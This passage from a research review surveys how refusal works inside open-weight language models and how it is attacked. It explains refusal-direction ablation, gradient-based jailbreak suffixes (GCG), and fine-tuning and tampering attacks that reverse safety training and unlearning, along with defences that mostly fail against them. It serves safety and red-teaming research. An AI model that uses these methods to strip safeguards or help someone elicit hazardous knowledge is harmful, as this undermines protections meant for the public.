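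An SAE describes a model's activations at one point using only a few active directions. A transcoder also uses only a few, but it predicts the output of a layer's feed-forward part from its input. This lets researchers trace how directions in one layer contribute to directions in later ones. A study of refusal might use an SAE to find a direction that becomes active on harmful requests, and transcoders to find what activates it.

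*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists ten models in the release, a base and a chat version at each of five sizes (270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters). Every layer of each model has SAEs at three places and transcoders for its feed-forward part. The two smallest sizes also have transcoders that span all layers. The announcement recommends residual-stream SAEs with about 262,000 directions for finding those linked to a behaviour. For tracing computations, it suggests 16,000 directions, because the compute required grows quickly.

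The SAEs for chat models matter most for studying refusal. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) took SAEs trained on the base models and trained them further on the Gemma chat models' replies to real users' prompts. This saved compute and lets researchers compare a direction before and after post-training, but it relies on the base and chat models sharing most of their directions. Earlier work at DeepMind suggests that they usually do, though this approach could miss a direction that exists only because of refusal training.

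Making the tools took far more resources than using them does. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. The release contains many dictionaries for each model, but a user can download just one. For the 27-billion-parameter model, whose activations hold 5,376 numbers, a dictionary of 262,144 directions has about 2.8 billion parameters (2 × 262,144 × 5,376).

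McDougall and colleagues write that SAEs introduce errors and miss some features entirely, and that researchers have no agreed way to measure their quality. They list detecting and explaining jailbreaks among the problems that the released tools "may help tackle", so the release is not evidence that the tools work for this. The team has also moved away from basic research on SAEs, though it hopes others will find them useful. As with probes, a direction that tracks refusal may not cause it.

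### Tools for other model families in 2026

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), released in May, is the closest counterpart to Gemma Scope 2. It has SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters, including two mixtures of experts. It is less suited to refusal research because only the Qwen3.5-27B SAEs come from a chat model, and the other six sets come from base models. All seven sets cover only the residual stream, whereas Gemma Scope 2 also covers the attention and feed-forward outputs.

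Llama users have older tools. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, and Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* adds more for both models. Goodfire has discontinued its API, but people can still use these SAEs because it released the weights. Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore and steer model internals, also lists SAEs by independent researchers for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, gpt-oss-20B and Olmo 3.

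In May 2026, Neuronpedia began offering natural language autoencoders, a newer kind of tool that describes activations in sentences. Anthropic had trained them for the chat versions of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. One network turns an activation into text, and a second is trained to rebuild the activation from that text. *NLA Models*, on kitft's Hugging Face page, lists the two networks for Llama 3.3 70B at 71 billion and 47 billion parameters. Together they would need 236 GB of memory at 16 bits, on top of the 140 GB for Llama itself. Researchers can avoid running them by using Neuronpedia's free API, which has a default limit of 120 requests an hour.

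Some of the 2026 tools work across model families. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced a browser for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models in June, and 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November. In August, *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) announced the release of the software that runs Neuronpedia. It gives researchers the same 34 access points in every supported model and includes a calculator that picks a suitable GPU. Lin compared its output with other engines' output on more than 50 models and found errors in some of those engines, so a surprising activation may be a software bug and is worth checking with a second library.

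### Where the criteria conflict

Four families show what a researcher gives up with each choice.

| Chat model | Base model published | Ready-made SAEs | Training data published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Yes, from several groups | No |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Yes | Yes, for every layer of both versions | No |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | Yes, for every layer of the base version | No |
| Olmo 3 7B | Yes | A few, from independent researchers | Yes |

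A study of which training examples taught a model to refuse has to use Olmo 3 or another fully open model, even though Gemma has much better tools. Gemma 3 is better for studying how refusal changes between the base and chat versions, because its SAEs cover both versions at five model sizes. A researcher can also develop a method on the 1-billion-parameter model with little compute, then test it on the 27-billion-parameter one. But Dubey and colleagues did not test Gemma 3, so the researcher would have to measure its baseline first.

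Llama 3.1 8B suits a new jailbreak measurement on a small budget because it has a low baseline, fits on one GPU and appears in many earlier papers. But it is over two years old, and results on it may not apply to models with newer safety training. This problem is worse for older models such as Llama 2-Chat. A study can run its main experiment on a recent model and repeat a smaller version on an old one, which makes the new result comparable with earlier papers at little extra cost.

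Size is the hardest criterion to compromise on because some behaviour appears only in large models. Most interpretability papers that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed used models well behind the best open ones. But a group that spends its whole budget on one run of a 405-billion-parameter model cannot repeat the run with other prompts or random seeds. For a first study of a mechanism, many careful runs on an 8-billion-parameter model are usually more useful, with a few runs through NDIF to check whether the result holds in a larger one.

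Licences rarely determine which model to use for a private experiment, but they matter when a researcher wants to publish an altered model. The terms can also differ between a model and the tools for studying it. For example, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 under a permissive Creative Commons licence, while the Gemma 3 models have their own terms of use.

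## What has access to the internals shown about refusal?

In many open chat models, refusal depends heavily on a single direction in the residual stream. Erasing that direction makes the model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in 13 models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Later research has applied their method to new kinds of model or tried to correct their conclusion.

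### How to find a refusal direction

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues ran each one on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and recorded its activations at every layer. They focused on the template tokens that follow the user's request, the last a model processes before replying.

For each layer and position, they took the average activation for each set of prompts and subtracted one from the other:

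*r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)*

This vector is the difference in means. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the request, which gives 160 candidates, one for each combination of layer and token. To choose one, the researchers tested the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. They wanted a vector that stopped refusals when they erased it, caused refusals when they added it, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour very little.

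In a toy model whose activations have only three numbers, harmful prompts might average (3, 1, 0) and harmless ones (1, 1, 0). The difference is (2, 0, 0), so the refusal direction points along the first coordinate.

### Adding the direction and projecting it out

To add the direction, a researcher adds *r* to the activations at every token position in the layer *r* came from. This moves a harmless prompt from (1.2, 0.9, 0.3) to (3.2, 0.9, 0.3), so its first number now looks like that of a harmful prompt.

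To remove the direction, the researcher scales *r* to length 1, which gives *r̂* = (1, 0, 0), and subtracts from each activation *x* the part that lies along *r̂*:

*x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂*

A harmful prompt at (2.5, 0.8, 1) has a dot product of 2.5 with *r̂*, so the researcher subtracts (2.5, 0, 0), which leaves (0, 0.8, 1). This is called projecting the direction out, or directional ablation. Arditi and colleagues did it at every layer and position so that no later layer could add the direction back.

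Researchers test whether the direction is necessary for refusal by removing it and checking whether the model still refuses. They test whether it is sufficient by adding it and checking whether the model refuses a harmless request, such as one for a pancake recipe.

A probe's success doesn't establish that erasing the information it detects would stop refusals, or that adding it would cause them. If the harmful prompts in a study happened to be longer than the harmless ones, a probe could separate the two sets by length alone, even though length might have no effect on refusal.

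Both causal tests supported the single-direction account. The models normally refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, but removing the direction sharply reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. On 159 requests from HarmBench, removing it raised the jailbreak success rate for Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%, though the result for Llama 2 depends strongly on the system prompt. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless instructions in a test that used 100 everyday tasks from the Alpaca dataset. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". An equivalent change to a model's weights makes the removal permanent.

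Removal did little damage to the models' other abilities. Scores on tests of knowledge, science questions and school mathematics mostly stayed within the margin of error. But every model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods. Gemma 7B, for example, fell from 47.1 to 44.7. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which may overlap with what the models learned to refuse.

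The refusal direction also helped to explain one kind of jailbreak. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually gibberish, that an attacker optimises and appends to a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues gave 128 harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B in three forms: unchanged, with one effective suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The refusal direction stayed strong in the activations with the random suffixes, but the effective suffix weakened it to about the level seen with harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction normally attend to the request, but they attended mostly to the effective suffix when it was present. The experiment tested only one effective suffix on one small model, so other jailbreaks may work differently.

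Arditi and colleagues called their result "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how best to find such a direction. They did not know what the direction represented, and suggested it might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. They warned that the finding might not hold for larger or proprietary models.

### One direction or several?

The difference in means gives one vector per layer and position, so it cannot reveal whether other directions also control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead started from a random vector and used gradients to adjust it toward three goals, keeping the model's weights fixed. Removing the vector should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

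The third goal reduces side effects. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA normally, 52.8 without the difference-in-means direction, and 56.7 without the direction that the gradient search found.

The same search can find several directions at once. A concept cone contains a few directions at right angles to one another and every mixture of them in positive amounts. Every direction in the cone has to control refusal. If (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) define a two-dimensional cone, for example, then (0.6, 0.8, 0) must also control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The weakest samples became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

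A five-dimensional cone does not necessarily mean that there are five mechanisms. If two directions are at right angles, removing one leaves the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers can still mix them. In Gemma 2 2B, removing one refusal direction weakened another at right angles to it in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore defined a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. They found several directions that nearly met this test and still controlled refusal, though the ones found later were less effective. Removing four or more of these together from Gemma 2 2B worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction, whereas removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not.

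This is good evidence that refusal in Gemma 2 2B has more than one part, but it does not show how many. The researchers trained the search on example replies they had produced with the original difference-in-means direction, so it may have missed parts of refusal that work differently.

Models also refuse for many reasons besides harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of prompt, including hate speech, questions too vague to answer, and requests that assume the model has a body. It covers Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

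Yet adding any of these directions had almost the same effect. With strong steering, Gemma refused at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer, whichever direction the researchers used. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusals. A direction derived from incomplete questions produced curt expressions of confusion, and one derived from requests about embodiment produced reminders that the model is not human.

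Joad and colleagues studied refusal in Gemma and Llama with ready-made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that predate Gemma Scope 2. They found a small core of features active across all kinds of refusal, and a long tail of features specific to one topic or style. The 11 directions probably look different because each mixes these features differently, though all of them draw on the core.

Their removal experiments are harder to interpret. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds of prompt together reversed 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals, depending on the model. Removing a direction computed from a single kind usually reversed far fewer, and removing the main safety direction reversed only 1.8% in Gemma. But the paper also describes safety refusals as collapsing after that direction is removed, which doesn't fit the 1.8% figure. The steering results are more consistent across the three models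 and suggest that one direction is enough to make a model refuse, even though refusal involves many features.

### Does the direction stand for harm or for refusal?

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated what the direction means. They read the activations of chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the template that follows it.

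Activations at the end of the request track whether it is harmful, while activations at the end of the template track whether the model is about to refuse. Harm and refusal usually go together, so the evidence comes from the models' mistakes. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the template they resembled those for harmless requests it accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern.

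Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, each at a different position. Adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests, so that test could not distinguish them. They then appended a question to each harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

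The change to "Certainly" is the stronger evidence in this result, because a direction that only promoted refusal words would not produce it. The "No" may have stayed unchanged because the refusal direction does not affect the model's assessment of harm, or because it simply makes negative words more likely. One of the researchers accepted something close to the second explanation in the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the team's post on the forum LessWrong. The researcher wrote that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name, and that the direction may work shallowly by eliciting refusal tokens.

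Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place, so a detector that reads the harmfulness signal can catch them. On Qwen2, such a detector correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreak prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot harmful content. The harmfulness signal also changed little after fine-tuning that made a model accept harmful requests. *HARC* (2026) presents a safety-training method that aims to make models more robust to jailbreak prompts by coupling the harmfulness and refusal directions.

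### Reasoning models

An ordinary chat model has to start its refusal with the first words of its reply, but a reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, and its refusal may be determined at any point in that chain. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) looked for that point in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

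Researchers collected 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, had each of four models write five chains of thought per prompt, and sampled five answers from each chain. In all four models, answers that followed the same chain differed much less than answers that followed different chains, which is evidence that the chain influences the answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the chain almost fully determined the answer.

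In the distilled Llama model, which learned to reason by imitating the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence could decide whether the model refused. For one prompt, five opening sentences with similar meanings led to average compliance scores between 0.00 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in the distilled Qwen model, which was also trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, refusal developed more gradually.

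Yamaguchi and colleagues also removed refusal directions, and this worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models. On 24 requests that all four models normally refused, average compliance scores after removal ranged from 0.29 to 0.89. Both extremes came from the distilled Llama model, which scored 0.29 after removal of a direction taken from the end of the prompt and 0.89 after removal of one taken from the chain of thought. The models also typically lost 5% to 30% of their scores on harmless reasoning tests, a much larger loss than Arditi and colleagues had found.

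In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the activations from the effect of the text. They gave the distilled Llama model 100 harmful requests that it normally refused and steered it away from refusal under different conditions.

| Steering during the answer | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
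| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Copied from a steered run | 48% |

Steering worked better with no chain of thought than with the original one, so the original text must have been reinforcing the refusal. In the last row, the model answered nearly half the requests without any change to its activations, so the text alone can also carry the effect of steering. A direction in the residual stream is therefore only part of how this model refuses. Yang and colleagues tested no other model, and the contrast with GPT-OSS-20B suggests that distilled models may not be typical.

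### Mixture-of-experts models

The router in a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of the many feed-forward blocks, or experts, in a layer. Earlier studies had identified "safety experts", which the router selects at different rates for harmful and harmless prompts. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) tested whether these experts produce refusals.

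The experiments used GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE 1B-7B, each with no system prompt and with two different system prompts that asked for safe behaviour. Subtracting a difference-in-means direction from the whole residual stream gave attack success rates of 66% to 94%, compared with 0% to 64% without intervention. This older method therefore also works on mixture-of-experts models, although the 64% baseline came from OLMoE, which had little refusal to remove.

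Marbut and colleagues then computed a direction from the output of one expert at a time. On average, the best single expert achieved 78% of the full direction's success rate, or 54% if it had to come from the same layer and token position as the full direction. Both averages overstate the effect because they do not subtract the baseline. For example, in Mixtral with no system prompt, one expert at the fixed position reached 49% of the full rate, or success on about 45% of requests, but the model complied with 46% without intervention. Subtracting the baselines lowers the averages to roughly 73% and 45%.

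The routing statistics were a poor guide to which experts affect refusal. A model can use an expert heavily when it refuses even if that expert has little effect on the refusal. Directions from the so-called safety experts beat directions from randomly chosen experts only in GPT-OSS 20B. Across the nine combinations of model and system prompt, the correlation between an expert's routing difference and its effect on refusal ranged from −0.35 to 0.32.

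### Why a multiple-choice test can hide refusal

Work on internals has also helped to explain why the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is misleading. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions measure hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Other researchers had already noticed that models refuse less often when they have to pick an option, and one team had shown this in 14 models using only the models' outputs. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) looks for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

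The models first received every question in open-ended form, ten times for Llama and eight for Qwen. Llama refused some questions most of the time, but it almost never refused the same questions in multiple-choice form. It picked the right letter on them about as often as on questions it had never refused.

To see what happened in between, they used a tuned lens, which turns a middle layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. With an open-ended question, the probability that Llama would start with "I", as in "I can't", rose gradually from about layer 11. With a multiple-choice question, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, and "I" stayed near zero. The refusal direction was also weaker with multiple-choice questions. At layer 11, the activations for questions that Llama usually refused had a cosine similarity with that direction of 0.11 to 0.12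 in open-ended form and about 0.035 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

To test for a causal effect, Epifantsev and colleagues switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from about 0.007 to 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. They conclude that choosing a letter competes with refusing.

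This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Some of the rise in "I" may occur only because probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering the scores of the letters automatically gives every other token a larger share. The test also can't show that an early choice of letter prevents refusal, because the ten heads sit in roughly layers 24 to 31, after the correct letter already scores higher than the others. In Qwen, switching off the heads did not restore refusal.

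In their simplest and most convincing experiment, the researchers varied the prompt. An instruction to reply with only a letter reduced the probability of "I" in Llama from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling the model that it faced a multiple-choice question, without that instruction, left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. The instruction had a similar effect in three wordings, and in Qwen. A WMDP score therefore measures what a model knows, and is little evidence of whether it would refuse the same question from a user.

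### Which results needed the weights?

Some of these findings rest only on text or token probabilities, so a researcher could in principle have made them through an API.

| Finding | What the researchers had to do | Could outputs alone have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| One direction can switch refusal on or off | Read and change activations | No |
| Several independent directions control refusal | Compute gradients and change activations | No |
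| Different refusals share a core of features | Run SAEs on activations | No, outputs show only the different styles |
| Models represent harm and refusal separately | Compare and change activations at two positions | No |
| The chain of thought affects refusal | Fix the chain and sample answers | Yes, if the service shows the full chain and lets the user supply one |
| Routing is a poor guide to which experts affect refusal | Read the router and change activations | No |
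| An instruction to give only a letter suppresses refusal | Vary the prompt and compare replies | Yes |
| Letter choice may compete with refusal inside Llama | Read activations and switch off attention heads | No |

Researchers could discover from outputs alone that the letter instruction suppresses refusal. A drop in the probability of refusal from 0.5 to 0.05 would show up in 100 sampled replies, even without token probabilities. They needed the weights to investigate the cause, which they still could not establish.

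The reasoning experiments also depend on access to the model, though less obviously. Yamaguchi and colleagues established the influence of the chain of thought by generating text alone. But Yang and colleagues point out that proprietary models do not show their unaltered reasoning, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on them.

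## Why attack a model whose safeguards its user can remove?

Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. Erasing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found has much the same effect and needs no training. Someone who can do either has little use for a clever prompt, yet most jailbreak research is about such prompts. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), catalogues 34 prompt-based methods published since 2023. Six need the target's weights, three need a surrogate model (an open model on which an attacker develops an attack before trying it on another), and the other 25 need only the target's replies.

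Researchers who attack a model on their own machine usually have one of three purposes, and each calls for a different kind of attack.

| Purpose | What the researcher may change | What a successful attack shows |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the worst case for an open release | Anything, including the weights | What a determined user could get from the model |
| Stand in for an API-only model | Only the prompt, since the real target accepts nothing else | Little, until the attack also works on the real target |
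| Test a defence or explain a failure | Whatever the defence should withstand | That the defence fails, or which part of the model failed |

Prompts are too weak a test for an open-weight model, because its developer needs to know how it will behave after someone retrains it. Few developers have published such results. Meta's reported tests of Llama 2 and Llama 3 included no tampering, meaning changes to a model's weights or activations. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) names OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

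Researchers sometimes use a local model as a substitute for a commercial one, working with the local model's gradients because the company keeps its own private. Since they aren't trying to get harmful answers from the local model, it doesn't matter that its safeguards can be removed.

For the third purpose, researchers study the local model itself. Arditi and colleagues needed Qwen 1.8B's activations to see an adversarial suffix weaken its refusal direction. Resistance to prompts also has some practical value in open models, because a company may build a customer-service assistant on Llama, and its customers can send messages but cannot change the weights.

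### How gradients guide a search for prompts

Early jailbreaks took human ingenuity, and attempts to automate them had mostly failed. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a successful automated attack that helped make Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat standard research subjects.

GCG leaves the harmful request as it is and looks for extra text that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. If *x* is the whole prompt and *y\** is a compliant opening, the search tries to make this quantity small:

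*L(x) = −log p(y\* | x)*

Raising the probability of the opening from 0.001 to 0.5 lowers *L* from 6.9 to 0.7. The search targets the opening because a harmful request has many possible answers, and a model that has begun to comply usually continues.

GCG uses gradients just to rank possible token swaps, because they give only a rough estimate of each swap's effect. It then runs the model on some of the promising swaps to see which really helps.

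Both steps need the weights, since an API that returns text gives the attacker neither the gradient nor the probability of the opening.

GCG elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna. When the model had to output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt, an earlier gradient method. Some of the prompts also worked on commercial chatbots, which is why open models became popular as surrogates.

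A compliant opening is only a proxy for a harmful answer, since a model can agree and then write something useless. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also describe searches over text as inefficient and close to random. Automated attacks consistently beat humans at fooling image classifiers, but the best attacks on language models, they write, often come from human experts. A failed GCG run is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

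### Prompts and tampering compared on the same models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested both kinds of attack on the same models. They applied eight unlearning methods, which try to remove hazardous biology knowledge and leave everything else intact, to the chat version of Llama 3 8B. They saved eight versions during training with each method and added one model that another team had published, for a total of 65.

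To measure what an attack recovered, they used the biology questions in the WMDP benchmark, on which guessing scores about 25%. They tried five input attacks:

- GCG and AutoPrompt, which both use gradients
- a search that uses token probabilities instead of gradients
- a method in which another language model writes and revises the prompt
- a prompt written by hand

Three of the six tampering attacks disturbed the embeddings, disturbed the activations in a middle layer, or deleted the least important weights. The other three fine-tuned the model, one on harmless general text and two on biology papers. Each attack had to work on any question, so that a higher score would reflect recovered knowledge and not a trick that forced a particular answer.

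| Unlearning method | Score with no attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 3 8B) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who used only prompts would conclude that representation rerouting had erased the knowledge, but tampering brought nearly all of it back. TAR resisted tampering best, but it wasn't much of a success as a defence, because the model often struggled to write fluently and its conversation score fell from 0.78 to 0.12 out of 1.

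Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 16 steps, though their list of settings includes a few runs of 25 to 50 steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on text from non-hazardous biology papers raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. One step on harmless text can hardly have taught the model the hazardous material, so most of it must still have been in the weights. Fine-tuning also took far less computation than GCG, which needed at least 5,120 runs of the model for each attack, while no fine-tuning attack took more than 50 training steps.

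#### What one attack reveals about another

Che and colleagues measured how much each of the 11 attacks raised each model's score, then applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that can account for many measurements. Three components explained 89% of the variation. Three would not have been enough if each attack exploited a separate weakness, so the attacks probably exploit related ones. The 89% figure may overstate how closely related they are, because eight versions of one model saved during the same training run are not independent cases.

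The next test was whether tampering could predict how well prompts would work. None of the unlearning methods had trained against the five input attacks, so these could stand in for attacks that nobody has invented yet. Tampering was informative in two ways:

- **As a predictor.** Models that gave way to the milder forms of tampering, such as deleting a few weights or fine-tuning on harmless general text, also tended to give way to prompts. Adding tampering results to a statistical model improved its predictions of the strongest input attack, from 0.77 to 0.83 on a measure where 1 is perfect. It did not consistently improve predictions of the average input attack.
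- **As a ceiling.** On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two stronger fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best input attack.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then supplied its own attack, which it kept secret from the researchers who built the defences. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

The study's second part used nine published versions of Llama 3 8B. Eight were meant to refuse harmful requests, some after special training against jailbreaks, and the ninth had been trained to comply with everything. Attacks succeeded on all nine. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five input attacks on the eight meant to refuse. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but nine models are too few for that to mean much, and the correlation between tampering and prompt attacks was unclear. Fine-tuning did not generally beat a multi-turn attack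 by the company Haize Labs, which limits how far the ceiling applies, although models that were weak against one tended to be weak against the other.

### Can tampering give a worst case for a closed model?

Che and colleagues think that tampering tests are useful even for models that the public can reach only through an API. Let *H(θ, x)* be the harmfulness of the reply that a model with weights *θ* gives to prompt *x*, and let *δ* be a change to the weights. Then:

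*max over x of H(θ, x) ≤ max over x and δ of H(θ + δ, x)*

The left side is the worst that anyone can do with prompts alone. The right side is the worst that anyone can do with prompts and tampering together, and it can't be smaller, because *δ* may be zero. A model that stayed safe under every possible change to its weights would therefore also be safe from every prompt.

But no experiment finds either maximum. A fine-tuning run gives one value below the right side, which isn't guaranteed to be above the left side. The ceiling is a pattern that Che and colleagues observed in descendants of a single 8-billion-parameter model. It failed on one model in 65, then on five, then against the multi-turn attack, and it may fail more often in larger models or other families.

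The ceiling can also be too high to guide a decision. With representation rerouting, the best of five prompts reached 28% and fine-tuning reached 66%. The 66% shows that the model still has the knowledge, but not how hard it would be to extract with prompts alone. If a company hosts the model behind input and output filters, tampering with the weights doesn't test those filters. Tampering success on the WMDP questions was also a poor predictor of how models did on AISI's separate biology evaluation.

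Finally, retraining Llama gives a rough ceiling only for Llama. To get one for a closed model such as Claude, Anthropic's staff or outside evaluators with fine-tuning access would have to tamper with the model itself. Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning access at their middle access level.

### Safeguards built to survive tampering

If a developer could build a safeguard that retraining did not remove, prompts would again be the main threat to an open model. Many teams have tried to build one. Rando and colleagues consider this harder than stopping jailbreaks, because the attacker can change the model as well as the prompt.

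Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, sort 15 defences against harmful further training by how they hinder an attacker. Some, including TAR, try to stop the training from making the model harmful. Others let it do so but make it ruin the model's general abilities too, leaving the attacker with a useless model. All of them are at a disadvantage because the defender acts once, before release, while the attacker decides afterwards how long to train.

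Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four open chat models, then ran the same fine-tuning attack on each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. A judge model scored replies from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request. The score rose in all 72 runs, by 0.37 on average. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after the attack, and the undefended one scored 0.528.

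One defence, a method called VAA, did hold on one model, the 7-billion-parameter chat model Zephyr, whose score never went above 0.07. The defended Zephyr was less capable from the start, scoring 0.43 on general tests against 0.66 without VAA. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between defences may be chance.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested more models and more kinds of tampering in *TamperBench*, attacking 21 open-weight models in nine ways. They searched for the settings that made each attack strongest, but counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that rule, an attack can look successful even when it has destroyed most of the model's general ability. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on the test when the search was free to maximise harmfulness alone.

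All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B with special defences, and most of these did no better than the ordinary version. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its general test score was 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. In early tests, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as the small ones. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, so a developer who adapts an open model for ordinary work can accidentally damage its safeguards.

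An attacker may not even have to retrain the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two well-known methods that involve no training. One of them, removing the refusal direction, raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 1% to 93% for Llama 3.1 8B with SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful training backfire. The method was less effective against the same model with TAR, raising the rate on BeaverTails, another set of harmful requests, from 5% to 26%.

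These rates count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack worked, so they overstate what one attempt would achieve. But ten variants chosen in advance achieved about 85% of the full rate on average. Kuo and colleagues also trained models to withstand removal of the direction. This cut the success rate on a small Gemma model from 93% to 49%, which is still too high to be safe.

They trace the problem to the assumption behind the defences that an attacker has to teach the model harmful behaviour. A pretrained model already has much of the relevant knowledge, and safety training only makes the model refuse to share it. In Che and colleagues' experiments, a single training step reversed unlearning, which also suggests that the knowledge was still in the model.

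#### Leaving the knowledge out

The obvious remedy is to keep the dangerous material out of the model's training data. The Deep Ignorance project trained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on data without hazardous biology and another on unfiltered data, and reported that the filtered model resisted retraining. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute what that resistance means.

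A model's attention depends on products of weights, so someone can multiply one set by a constant, divide another by the same constant, and leave every answer unchanged. For example, weights of 6 and 2 have the same product as weights of 3 and 4. But training starts from the individual weights, so the two versions learn at different speeds. Rosati and colleagues rescaled the filtered model this way and fine-tuned it on hazardous biology questions. After 293 training steps, it answered 69.3% of its training questions correctly, compared with 58.5% for the original filtered model and 68.9% for the unfiltered one.

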